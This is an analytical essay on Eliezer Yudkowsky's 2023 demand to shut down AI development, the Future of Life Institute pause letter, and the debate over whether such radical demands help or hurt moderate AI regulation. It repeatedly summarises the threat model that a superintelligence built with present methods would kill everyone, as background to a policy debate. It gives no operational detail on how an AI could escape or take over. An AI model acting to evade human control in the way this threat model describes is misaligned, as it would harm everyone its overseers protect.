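# Calls for a Global Halt to AI Development and Their Effect on Moderate Regulation

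## The 2023 demand to shut down AI, and what a radical flank is

Calls for a global halt to AI development demand that governments everywhere stop the building of the most advanced AI systems, with no fixed date for starting again. The best-known is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in TIME on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky had warned for two decades that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. Many people who shared some of his worry asked for far less. They wanted moderate regulation, which lets AI development continue under conditions such as tests of new models, reports to a regulator, outside audits, licences and liability for harm.

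Beside these people, Yudkowsky was what sociologists call a radical flank, the part of a movement whose goals or methods are perceptibly more extreme than those of the rest. A radical flank effect is the change, for better or worse, that the flank causes in the moderates' support or success. Supporters and critics of Yudkowsky's article have argued ever since about whether it helped or hurt the moderates who want AI regulated.

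### The open letter

Yudkowsky was responding to another appeal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused organisations and with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is dated 22 March, but most of the public first heard of it about a week later.

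The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Training means fitting a model to enormous amounts of data, and for the largest models it takes a huge amount of computing power. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

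The pause made the news, but much of the letter proposed moderate regulation. The signatories wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. On 31 March, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the staff stressed that they were not asking for a ban on AI research or the withdrawal of systems already on the market. Very few companies could train anything more powerful than GPT-4. The staff conceded that the rules on their list would take longer than six months to write. They hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate, and cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with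 recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar had agreed on safety rules.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Nate Soares, the executive director of MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked. The two appeals therefore came from overlapping camps, which may have made them harder for outsiders to tell apart.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that he respected those who had and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He thought the danger begins when an AI becomes smarter than people, and that a laboratory might pass that point without noticing because nobody can calculate in advance when it will come. He argued that researchers do not know how to make such a system care about human beings, and that the most likely result of building one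 under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

He thought a solution could reasonably take thirty years or more, half the time AI research had taken to get from its founding idea to the models of 2023. He also thought nobody would survive a first failure to learn from it. On those premises, a six-month delay would achieve almost nothing. He said he would have backed the pause if it had been part of a plan under which humanity survived, but he knew of no such plan.

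The same reasoning led him to address governments rather than companies. He wrote that many researchers who expect a catastrophe keep working because they believe others would carry on if they quit. This is a collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly given what the others do, but the group still gets a result few of its members want. The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone.

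### What Yudkowsky asked for

In the article, Yudkowsky mainly called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, he wrote, it should make clear to China that it was not seeking an advantage. He considered one exemption, for systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

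He also wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which companies train their models). This differed from the open letter as sharply as the missing end date did, because the institute's pause would have let existing clusters keep running for any purpose except training a model stronger than GPT-4.

Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for whatever training remained, and he wanted governments to lower it over the years, though he gave no figure. The ceiling has to fall because a model's strength depends on the efficiency of the training method as well as the amount of computation. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the computation, the ceiling must drop by roughly half to keep the strongest permitted system at the same level.

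He wanted governments to track every GPU sold and to make agreements immediately so that the banned work would not move abroad. On tracking, he was fairly close to the open letter, whose signatories had also asked governments to track large pools of computing power.

On enforcement, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services learned that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear powers, he wrote, should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

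He did not intend these demands as an opening bid to be negotiated down. In a note he added two days later, he said that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die. He did not soften his position afterwards. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he told the New York Times, while promoting a book on the subject, that any outcome short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

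### Treaty or call for violence

Within a day, critics were quoting the article as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied on 30 March in an addendum to the TIME text. He argued that all politics rests on force: people who defy a law go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape, and an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell, who thought that vague language about killing let governments win support for brutal policies by hiding the harm they did. Yudkowsky said he had stated the harm his own proposal could do openly, so that honest opponents could argue that it was too great. He said that critics who accused him of calling for violence were instead punishing him for candour.

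The addendum relies on a distinction between lawful and unlawful force. Yudkowsky gave the example of local zoning rules, many of which he thinks are bad. The state ultimately backs these rules with force, but a man who shot a city councillor over them would do wrong, and would misuse language if he claimed that the councillor had been violent first. Yudkowsky also warned that people who blur this distinction may encourage actual terrorism.

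A second addendum, dated 31 March, addressed the sentence about nuclear war, which some readers had taken as a proposal for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky denied this and said he still supported the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data center by conventional means, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He also wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he thought unclear signals about what would trigger a war had helped to start both world wars.

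Much of this defence holds. Yudkowsky addressed governments, attached a condition to the strike, and asked no private person to attack anything. In ordinary speech, people who call for violence want somebody to do harm outside the law, usually soon. But the comparison with everyday law enforcement covers only part of his proposal, because the strike clause concerns a country that has not signed the treaty and so has not accepted its penalties. Yudkowsky agreed with critics that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called it extraordinary for an alliance to declare itself ready to strike an outsider. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Israel acted alone and without a treaty's authority, so the raid shows that states sometimes do such things but is little evidence that doing them amounts to enforcing a law.

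Some people close to Yudkowsky's circle saw the difficulty at once. Someone posted a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take the risk of extinction seriously. One commenter described the article as a call for governments to "pre-commit to pre-emptive military strikes", even against nuclear powers, and took it as a reason to be more wary of arguments that lead from very high stakes to extreme acts. This describes the clause more accurately than either slogan, because states rather than vigilantes would carry out the strikes, and the strikes would be acts of war.

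### The first reception

The demand came up at a White House briefing within a day, though without the part about airstrikes. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records the exchange on 30 March. A reporter began with the open letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre said the letter raised challenges that the administration had addressed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and that officials were working on a common federal approach.

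Peter Doocy of Fox News then cited Yudkowsky, a MIRI expert who held that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause, and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies both men. The room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery. Doocy said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She returned to the federal process and added that officials had seen the letter and understood its authors' concerns. Asked next whether AI could become self-aware, she said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, then thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter introduced a question about a journalist detained in Russia as a little more serious.

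Journalists who read the whole article mostly noticed its last demands. Data Center Dynamics, a trade site, headlined its report *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, though it included the full passage further down, with the reference to a country outside the agreement. Futurism's writer said that Yudkowsky wanted to "militantly put an end to" AI "by any means necessary", a phrase Yudkowsky had not used, but concluded that his view might be worth a hearing. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a hostile piece in his newsletter Pirate Wires, Mike Solana referred to "the AI doomer suggestion we start bombing data centers". ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.) Solana left out the treaty and the country defying it, and presented a last resort as a plan for the near future.

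Vice covered the nuclear sentence under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* and argued that Yudkowsky was prepared to kill billions of people to prevent something he merely fears. This reading is harsher than the text but has some basis, since Yudkowsky did rank nuclear war as the lesser disaster. However, he compared it with extinction, while the headline compares it with developing advanced AI. The two comparisons are equivalent only to a reader who already accepts that advanced AI would kill everyone. Business Insider instead opened its report with the demand to shut everything down and compared it with the milder open letter.

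### How a radical flank helps or harms

Jo Freeman, a political scientist, introduced the phrase "radical flank" in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975) to describe revolutionary women's groups that could make other feminist organisations appear respectable by comparison. Herbert Haines, a sociologist, coined the term "radical flank effect" and tried to measure it. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), he tracked moderate Black organisations' income from outside sources between 1957 and 1970 and found that it grew as a more radical wing emerged. The prevailing view had been that militants provoked a white backlash that harmed moderates. Nearly half of his income figures were estimates or missing because two large organisations would not disclose their complete accounts, though the records of moderate bodies such as the NAACP were thorough.

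A radical flank can help moderates by making them seem mild in comparison. It can also help by creating a crisis. Authorities who face disorder may make concessions to the moderates to be rid of the radicals, as when they accepted trade unions to stave off demands for workers' control of production. The 2023 demand for a halt could hardly have helped in the second way, because a magazine article creates no disorder for authorities to end.

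The harm comes through guilt by association, which psychologists call assimilation. People see moderates and radicals as one group, so the moderates look more extreme. Opponents have good reason to encourage this, and scholars of movements expect it to work best where politics is already polarised. Both contrast and guilt by association depend on whether the audience keeps the two groups apart, so one article may have opposite effects on two readers. The White House exchange can be read both ways. Jean-Pierre had a sober answer ready for the letter and laughed at the prophecy, which looks like contrast. But when she had to answer the prophecy, she spoke of the letter and the concerns behind it, as if both had come from the same people. The transcript can't show what she would have said about the letter if the article had never appeared.

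The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that people can propose at a given time without others dismissing them out of hand. Contrast changes how moderates look beside a more radical group, whereas a shift in the window changes which subjects people can discuss, even if nobody compares the two groups. A legislator who wants audits of AI companies may find that colleagues no longer regard the topic as science fiction once a well-known magazine has printed a demand to close the companies' data centers. A month before Yudkowsky's demand appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post reprinted by Data Center Dynamics that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding when artificial general intelligence was "extremely outside the Overton Window". If Altman was right, Yudkowsky had already widened the window once,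 in favor of building the technology he wanted to stop.

The moderates' own choices also matter. Devashree Gupta, a political scientist, modeled this in 2002 as a two-move game. The moderates first decide whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and those in power then decide whether to make concessions. If the moderates have distanced themselves, any concession goes to them alone, which is the classic positive flank effect. Otherwise it goes to the movement as a whole. If those in power refuse, a strong government can suppress the entire movement. If the government is too weak to do that, moderates who distanced themselves lose ground to the radicals. The institute's staff only partly distanced themselves on 31 March, when they explained that a pause was not a ban but did not mention Yudkowsky or his article.

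Scholars use "radical" to describe both extreme goals and extreme tactics, such as blockades, property damage or violence, which makes the idea of a radical flank harder to apply. A group can block a motorway to demand a small change in the tax code, and a professor can call for the abolition of private property in an academic paper. Some of the best-known research concerns tactics. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to see how an armed group fighting at the same time affected them. They found no general pattern, although individual cases pointed in both directions. This is weak evidence about the effect of an article calling for AI to be shut down. Psychologists have since begun to vary goals and tactics separately in experiments.

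On this scheme, the 2023 halt demand had a radical goal and an ordinary tactic. Yudkowsky wrote an article and some addenda, and broke no law. Whether a goal is radical always depends on what it is compared with. A six-month pause looked drastic next to the White House's set of principles, but modest next to an indefinite moratorium. The enforcement clause makes the classification less certain. It is part of the goal, because it describes what governments would do under a treaty that does not exist, but what it describes is bombing, and a reader who sees only the headline may associate Yudkowsky with people who plant bombs. The halt demand could then expose more moderate groups to the suspicion that usually falls on violent ones, although nobody had done anything violent. Opponents of AI rules later used the airstrike line in this way.

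The letter and the article also both came out in March 2023, so the timing of a later change in opinion or policy cannot show which of them caused it. The demand to shut AI down may have helped the people who wanted testing, reporting, audits and liability by making their rules look reasonable and worth discussing, or it may have hurt them by letting opponents present everyone who worried about AI as an extremist.

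## The argument that the demand helped moderates, and the argument that it hurt them

Most people who have argued about the effect of Yudkowsky's article wanted governments to regulate AI. They often agreed about the danger but differed over strategy. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay from the AI safety community, uses "radicals" for people at MIRI and the campaign group Pause AI who press for costly restrictions on AI development, and "moderates" for people who look for cheap precautions that AI companies might accept. The essayist works as a moderate but does not necessarily think the radicals are wrong. So whether people think a halt would be good policy does not determine whether they welcome or regret Yudkowsky's demand for one in a magazine.

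Longtime readers of Yudkowsky disagreed about whether his demand would help or hurt moderates as soon as the article came out. One expected it to make things harder for other safety researchers. Another thought it was excellent for getting real policy change and could not see why it would hurt anyone else's proposals. This reader worried more about the open letter, because if a poorly designed pause failed, people might not listen to a better proposal later. A third had seen almost only praise in Yudkowsky's own circle, but reported that the prevailing reaction inside a leading AI laboratory was that he seemed unhinged.

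### Four ways the demand could have helped

People who think the article helped usually say that it moved the Overton window. They may mean any of four things, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

People who say the demand helped moderates may mean that it made moderate proposals look mild by contrast. A congressional aide who has just read a demand to close the world's large data centers may think a licence for large training runs sounds cautious. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, a short essay, advises supporting a more radical policy alongside a sensible one to bring the sensible one into the Overton window. To test the claim, researchers have to compare how people judge licensing when they have just heard of the halt and when they have not, and psychologists have run experiments along these lines. A rise in support for licensing after March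 2023 would prove little, since many people were using ChatGPT for the first time in those months and that may have shaped their opinions.

The same essay describes an opposite effect. Someone who wants to push a policy outside the range of acceptable options can make it look radical by inventing a new middle position. The essay illustrates this with explorers in a cave where stones have begun to fall. Some want to go deeper and some want to leave at once. The moderates suggest helmets and a slower descent, and they complain about "cave doomers". When a big rock comes down, the moderates finally persuade the reckless to put on helmets, and nobody leaves. On this view, supporters of a halt lose ground whenever a licensing scheme gains from looking moderate, because the halt then looks more extreme.

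The claim about attention is that officials and journalists began to discuss extinction as a possible result of AI, which gave people who wanted testing or audits an audience. The most detailed first-hand account comes from a policy researcher who posted as Akash and later as Orpheus, in a published conversation, Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. In May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, he held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He had expected some of them to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most had no firm opinion and wanted someone to explain basics such as what a large language model is. Some said they already worried about something like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He came away thinking that the window in Washington was "extremely wide".

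Akash pointed out some of the weaknesses of this evidence himself. Staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, and none would have told him that he had wasted their time. Only about four of the people he met seemed both to care a lot about extinction and to be able to help a bill advance. He also gave staffers a milder message than Yudkowsky's, presenting AI as a global security risk and rarely dwelling on superintelligence or loss of control, which he later thought was a mistake. From the end of May he could cite a one-sentence statement by his own organisation, signed by many leading researchers and company heads, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. His account shows that staff were willing to listen, but not that the article in TIME had made them willing.

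Gabriel Alfour devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to take the issue directly to institutions. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argued that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Before his campaign began, he wrote, many experts had warned him that he could not raise these subjects, or binding regulation, with politicians. He thinks these experts worried too much about respectability because they took the obstacle to be persuasion rather than ignorance. If he is right, almost any publicity helps, including a shocking article. But a campaign that informs lawmakers calmly can succeed with or without an earlier ultimatum in a magazine.

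It is also unclear how new the attention was. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought no world leader had known the debate existed until that week. Another replied that Barack Obama had discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with Wired in 2016, and that a report by his administration had cited papers from MIRI. The subject did come up more publicly than before, but the publicity did not make people believe the warning. On the Effective Altruism Forum's thread about *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader compared the clip of the White House briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts laugh off two astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth.

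The bargaining argument treats a halt as a high opening demand, from which a halfway settlement may still include audits and liability. In May 2024, Tyler Johnston supported this argument in the discussion under *tlevin's Quick takes*, Trevor Levin's running page of short posts. He cited anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the 10 and 45 among those who had seen the 65. Johnston added that retailers seem to trust the effect, since almost everything on Amazon is "on sale" from an inflated list price.

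Anchoring has strong experimental support, but it fits this case badly. Prices and percentages lie on a single scale, whereas an audit and a halt are different kinds of policy. Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power could have served as an anchor, but he did not give a figure. A seller who asks for too much can refuse to sell, but Yudkowsky had nothing to withhold from Congress and did not intend to settle. Supporting the bargaining claim would require evidence of a negotiation in which lawmakers accepted milder rules to end the demand for a halt.

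Finally, the demand may have made people more willing to say what they already thought. Social scientists call it "preference falsification" when people hide their real opinions because they think others would disapprove. Johnston cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that a person who says something controversial in public can set off a chain reaction. Suppose that one official will admit to being worried about AI once anyone well known has done so, a second will once two people have, and a third once three have. A single statement by a well-known person is then enough to get all three officials to speak, although none of them has changed their mind. Johnston thought it possible that lawmakers were hiding their views on AI in this way, but he conceded that much of the evidence for such chain reactions is historical.

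Akash's meetings partly fit this picture, because he found aides who were privately worried. But many of them told him they were glad somebody else was working on the problem and had no plans to work on it themselves. They may have had other priorities rather than views they were afraid to share. Advocates were more clearly holding back. In the same conversation, Orpheus and hath discussed the pressure on people in AI safety to say what would be well received instead of what they believed. One fairly prominent person in AI governance told Akash not to hold the meetings at all. All this was at least a month after Yudkowsky's TIME article appeared, so if it had given these people permission to speak, they were slow to do so. Another advocate later complained that moderates kept promising in private to support strong rules when the time was right, then stayed quiet even after Geoffrey Hinton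 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, had warned publicly about extinction.

Johnston did not claim to have proved any of this. He agreed with much of what Levin had written and thought most people should be very uncertain about the effect of radical proposals. He judged that research on radical flanks favoured a positive effect on public support for moderate demands, though he noted that some of it pointed the other way. Levin replied that Johnston's points were "pretty compelling".

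### Poisoning the well and turning the ratchet

Levin, who worked for a funder of AI policy projects, had made the case against radical proposals on 30 April 2024. He thought that people in AI safety policy relied too much on the metaphor of the Overton window. The model allows for a proposal to backfire and narrow the window. But Levin suspected that the metaphor led people to overlook this danger, because nobody who tries to open a real window closes it by accident.

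Levin preferred two other metaphors. One was "poisoning the well", meaning that a proposal can make its author, the author's allies and their other ideas look unreasonable by association. Levin thought that policymakers rely heavily on signs of credibility and consensus because they have very little time for any one subject and cannot check most arguments themselves. An aide who remembers that "the AI safety people" want to bomb data centers may therefore pay less attention when a different AI safety person proposes a plan for testing models. Levin thought this loss of credibility could be larger than any gain from making milder policies look reasonable.

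The other picture was the ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. A small reform that succeeds is hard to undo and makes the next one easier. Levin's example was the executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Levin thought the rule's value went well beyond the reports, because a government office would now have the job of collecting information about advanced AI and the legal authority to do it. Its staff would gain experience, and people would come to think it natural for the government to know these things. Later reformers could expand the office and its powers, which is easier than creating them. Levin doubted that this would have happened if advocates had worked only on their ideal policy.

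Heramb Podar similarly wrote in *Heramb Podar's Quick takes* that governments move in small increments, perhaps monitoring a risk first and only later requiring audits. He added that policymakers rarely look beyond the end of their terms and that a sweeping measure usually needs a precedent of similar size. A global halt to a commercial technology has no obvious precedent of that size, so on Podar's account it would fail even with officials who found it respectable.

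Small wins have the advantage of being possible, but Levin's argument also depends on their lasting, and the ratchet has since failed to hold in Levin's own example. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting rule lost its basis. Some of the officials' experience may have survived, but the legal authority that Levin had hoped to see expanded did not. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, because a new president can revoke it alone, but even statutes may be less secure than they were. In July 2025, two weeks after Trump signed a large package of tax breaks and spending cuts, the Semafor reporter David Weigel published a column headed *Republicans have stopped fearing 'the ratchet effect'*.

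In the discussion that followed, Levin wrote that he regularly heard people cite the airstrike line, as "bombing datacenters," as an example of a clearly extreme idea. Sometimes the comparison seemed to make a less radical idea more reasonable to the speaker. Other times the speaker used it to argue that "doomers" want crazy things and should be ignored. Often, he wrote, people took it as a sign that the doomers were socially clumsy or did not understand politics.

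This testimony is more mixed than Levin's conclusion. He reported hearing both contrast and guilt by association "sometimes", and the complaint about clumsiness "often". That complaint may be the most damaging to a lobbyist, but it concerns competence, so a moderate can answer it by arriving well prepared, which would not answer the charge of belonging to a dangerous sect. Levin did not say how many people he had heard, or whether they were lawmakers, aides or other advocates.

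A commenter called freedomandutility agreed with Levin and wrote that Yudkowsky's "public discussion of nuking data centres" had poisoned the well. The commenter thought that proposals so far outside the Overton window could also mobilise people who already opposed AI safety policies. But Yudkowsky had proposed conventional strikes. An aide who had never read the article was unlikely to remember the treaty if a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum misremembered the strikes as nuclear a year later.

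### Whether radical ideas are what puts policymakers off

Akash's reply, on Levin's page, disputed the argument's premise. He had asked some 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety community what annoyed them about meetings or made a meeting feel like a waste of time. None had complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. The nearest complaint was about groups that did not understand why something could not happen. Such a group might think its idea was great, not realize that it needed one committee's approval and another's money, and then get upset at the delay. Akash concluded that advocates make policymakers less receptive to other advocates by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want. Many of the officials he knew were curious about the more speculative dangers, including the possibility of AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

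The answers carry some weight because Akash asked an open question that did not invite praise for radical ideas. But he asked about meetings, and a policymaker recalling tiresome visitors will not think of Yudkowsky's demand, which reached people through a magazine article and other people's jokes about it. Akash could also question only people who were willing to talk to him. If an office had decided in 2023 that everyone worried about extinction was a crank, its staff would have been less likely to answer his email and be included in his count.

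Levin accepted that radical proposals are not necessarily ill-informed, but argued that they tend to be. The more radical or unfamiliar an idea is, the better its advocate has to explain it, and radical policies are usually harder to carry out. Levin contrasted making a small change to export control law, which is simple, with creating a new agency to license training runs, which is very complicated. An advocate of the agency is much more likely to be the visitor who does not understand the committees.

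He added that such an agency was outside the Overton window in Washington. A year earlier, Akash had described a licensing regime to congressional staff, who often asked whether he had draft legislation. Both accounts can be true. Aides may have asked out of interest or politeness, and the window may have narrowed between the summer of 2023 and the spring of 2024. The difference matters for judging the halt demand because licensing is one of the moderate policies the demand was supposed to make respectable.

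A proposal that sounds crazy to one group of officials may sound ordinary to another. In a later discussion, someone who worked on policy in Washington could not see why advocates treated the airstrike clause as a gaffe. American officials have said openly that they might answer some cyberattacks with military force. This person wrote that the gaffe in those circles would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out force against it. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had done little to reach such readers, because he had not explained how states would come to an agreement or how sure they could be of detecting a breach. On this view, which is close to what Akash had argued, the poor explanation did the damage, and the radical goal might have been taken seriously if he had explained it better.

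Akash also disputed the record. The events he counted as clearly positive were the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Hinton's departure from Google, warnings from Bengio and the investor Ian Hogarth, "and even Yudkowsky's TIME article". Levin agreed about most of the list, but he was unsure whether the open letter had helped or harmed, and the article's inclusion surprised him. He regarded the article as a very different kind of act, because Yudkowsky had told specific governments to take specific extreme actions, while Hinton, Bengio and the statement had warned of a danger.

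This distinction weakens the claim that the demand for a halt helped moderates by drawing attention. If the warnings of 2023 were enough to get extinction discussed, the demand added only a remedy, which was the part critics found easiest to mock. Akash could answer that journalists ignore warnings that come without a demand. Peter Doocy's question at the White House is some evidence for each side, since it covered both the warning and the remedy.

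Akash also argued that opponents of regulation gain by making any rule look authoritarian or crazy, and that they often add that the people who propose strong policies are embarrassing everyone else. On this view, moderates who distance themselves from radicals may be helping these opponents, who would call them extremists anyway. Levin replied that this argument can be used against any criticism. Groups with a radical strategy also have reasons to play down awkward facts, he wrote, because their funding depends on the strategy and their friends admire boldness. He was right that a motive does not make a criticism false, but Akash's point suggests a useful test. If opponents attacked mild bills as extreme before March 2023, or attacked them afterwards without mentioning Yudkowsky, then his article hurt the moderates less than Levin feared.

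### Small steps or large packages

Levin had claimed that the more effective people in Washington mostly look for small wins that make the next request smaller. He later offered the farm lobby as a model. It quietly makes friends with everyone and collects tens of billions of dollars a year in subsidies, which he thought it had built up gradually.

A commenter with long experience of Washington disagreed. The commenter wrote that Congress passes fewer bills than at any other time in the modern period, and that those it passes tend to be large. Some transform an area of policy, as the Affordable Care Act did for health insurance and the CHIPS Act did for the semiconductor industry. Others are packages that Congress has to pass, such as the periodic renewal of the Federal Aviation Administration's powers, and members attach many smaller proposals to them. The commenter also doubted that policymakers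 care much about credibility and consensus, except to some degree in the executive branch. The commenter concluded that Congress currently rewards big requests, and could not think of anyone influential who had adopted the opposite strategy.

Later descriptions of Congress support the point about packages. According to a July 2026 legal analysis (Thomson Reuters, 2026), nearly 30 per cent of members have changed since the 2022 elections, and many newer members and staff have learned the job through omnibus packages, stopgap funding bills and negotiations led by party leaders. *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) describes a debate among political scientists over whether, in moving away from orderly committee work, Congress has become less able to make laws or has adapted to stay productive when the parties are far apart.

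None of this settles the argument in favour of radical demands. A must-pass bill is a good place for a modest clause on reporting or testing, because few members will vote against the whole bill to stop it. Levin's small wins could pass this way. Congress may well prefer large bills but still have no interest in a halt, which is far more radical than the big laws on the commenter's list. The CHIPS Act, for example, gave public money to an industry that wanted it, while Yudkowsky asked Congress to help shut down the most ambitious work of some of the country's richest companies.

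Akash was not convinced that small requests had a better record either. He could name many successful organisations in other fields that took a hard line and seemed to gain influence from their ideological purity. He wrote that hardly any AI safety group had won anything tangible, and that the few that had ranged from radical to moderate. Levin disagreed, citing Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act, a broad law that regulates AI according to its risks. He thought the Future of Life Institute, which he considered radical, had probably been important to the AI Act, along with several more moderate groups. He could not say which strategy deserved credit for the executive order, but he thought most people would consider its contents minor requests compared with licensing or a pause.

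Levin's examples don't clearly support his side. If a group that had asked for a pause helped pass a moderate law, its radical request had not shut it out of the negotiations. However, the institute had asked for a pause of only six months and had not proposed enforcing it with airstrikes.

### Interested witnesses

Nearly everything in this exchange is recollection by people with a stake in the answer. Levin's work involved funding AI policy, and he had reason to care about the field's reputation. Akash had helped draft the Center for AI Safety's statement, which he then listed among the successes. Alfour was defending his own campaign. None of them spoke to a representative sample of Congress, and none recorded what the people they spoke to had thought before March 2023. Levin said in his first post that he did not know of much systematic evidence on either side, and asked for some.

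Honest witnesses can also draw opposite conclusions from the same events. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of MIRI, who argues that people should state their fears about AI plainly, describes a dispute with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Each thought the events supported the view they already held, and Soares concluded that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views". But the friend later said that the endorsements Soares was collecting for a book on the danger were slightly breaking their model of the Overton window. This is worth more than most of the testimony here because the friend was revising their own earlier opinion, though it comes to us through Soares.

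The disagreement depends on several facts that could be checked. Levin's account requires officials to think less of people who never endorsed an airstrike because somebody else did, while Akash's requires officials to judge each visitor by what that visitor says. Experiments can show whether members of the public distinguish a moderate group from a radical one, although the results may not apply to congressional aides. Opponents' speeches and advertisements can show how often they used the airstrike line, against which bills, and whether they had enough other material. The legislative record can show whether moderate rules followed the demand closely enough, and through the right people, for it to have contributed to them.

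Akash thought that people who expect voluntary standards to be nearly enough will naturally value small wins, while those who think far more is needed will value whoever raises the alarm. Levin thought the choice depended on how much time was left, not just on how pessimistic someone was. If dangerous AI were only about three years away, he wrote, small reforms would have no time to build on one another, and it would be better to take "a 2% shot" at the policy that would actually work. If it were five years away, he thought, an advocate would be in a better position in 2029 after winning a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026.

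## The argument that the demand should be judged on its merits

Levin and Akash both asked how a radical demand affects other people's proposals. The people who demand a halt care much less about this. They ask for a halt because they think anything milder will fail, and they would ask for it even if nobody were proposing milder rules. In their view, lawmakers should judge a halt on its merits, as they would any other policy, by asking whether continued AI development is likely to kill everyone and whether a halt would prevent it.

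An advocate who calls for a halt so that licensing will look mild intends a flank effect. One who calls for a halt because they want it may also make licensing look milder, or more suspect, but only as a side effect. Readers may react the same way to both, since they have to guess at the motive. But the first advocate can drop the demand once the licensing bill has passed, or as soon as the demand starts to do harm, while the second has no reason to stop at either point. Yudkowsky wanted a halt, so any effect his article had on moderates was incidental.

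### Why a partial rule would not be a partial success

The argument starts from Yudkowsky's prediction that a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks, will very probably kill everyone if companies build one with present methods. Regulators of aircraft or medicines can begin with weak rules and tighten them after each accident, but nobody would be alive to tighten AI rules after an extinction. On this view, a rule succeeds only if it prevents that catastrophe. A law that requires safety reports but lets companies keep training ever larger models would not prevent it, however good the reports are.

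Finally, the argument appeals to honesty. A lawmaker who hears an expert ask for annual reports will reasonably conclude that the expert sees a problem that annual reports can handle. An expert who privately expects extinction has then misled the lawmaker about the fact that matters most to the decision, even if everything the expert said was true.

The argument is weakest where it moves from outcomes to rules, because extinction either happens or does not, but a rule can slightly change its probability. Suppose that mandatory testing lowers the chance of extinction from 95 to 90 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, that saves 400 million lives in expectation, as many as a rule that lowers the chance from 10 to 5 per cent. Someone who expects extinction should therefore still want the testing rule, unless they believe that partial rules barely affect the odds or make a halt less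 likely.

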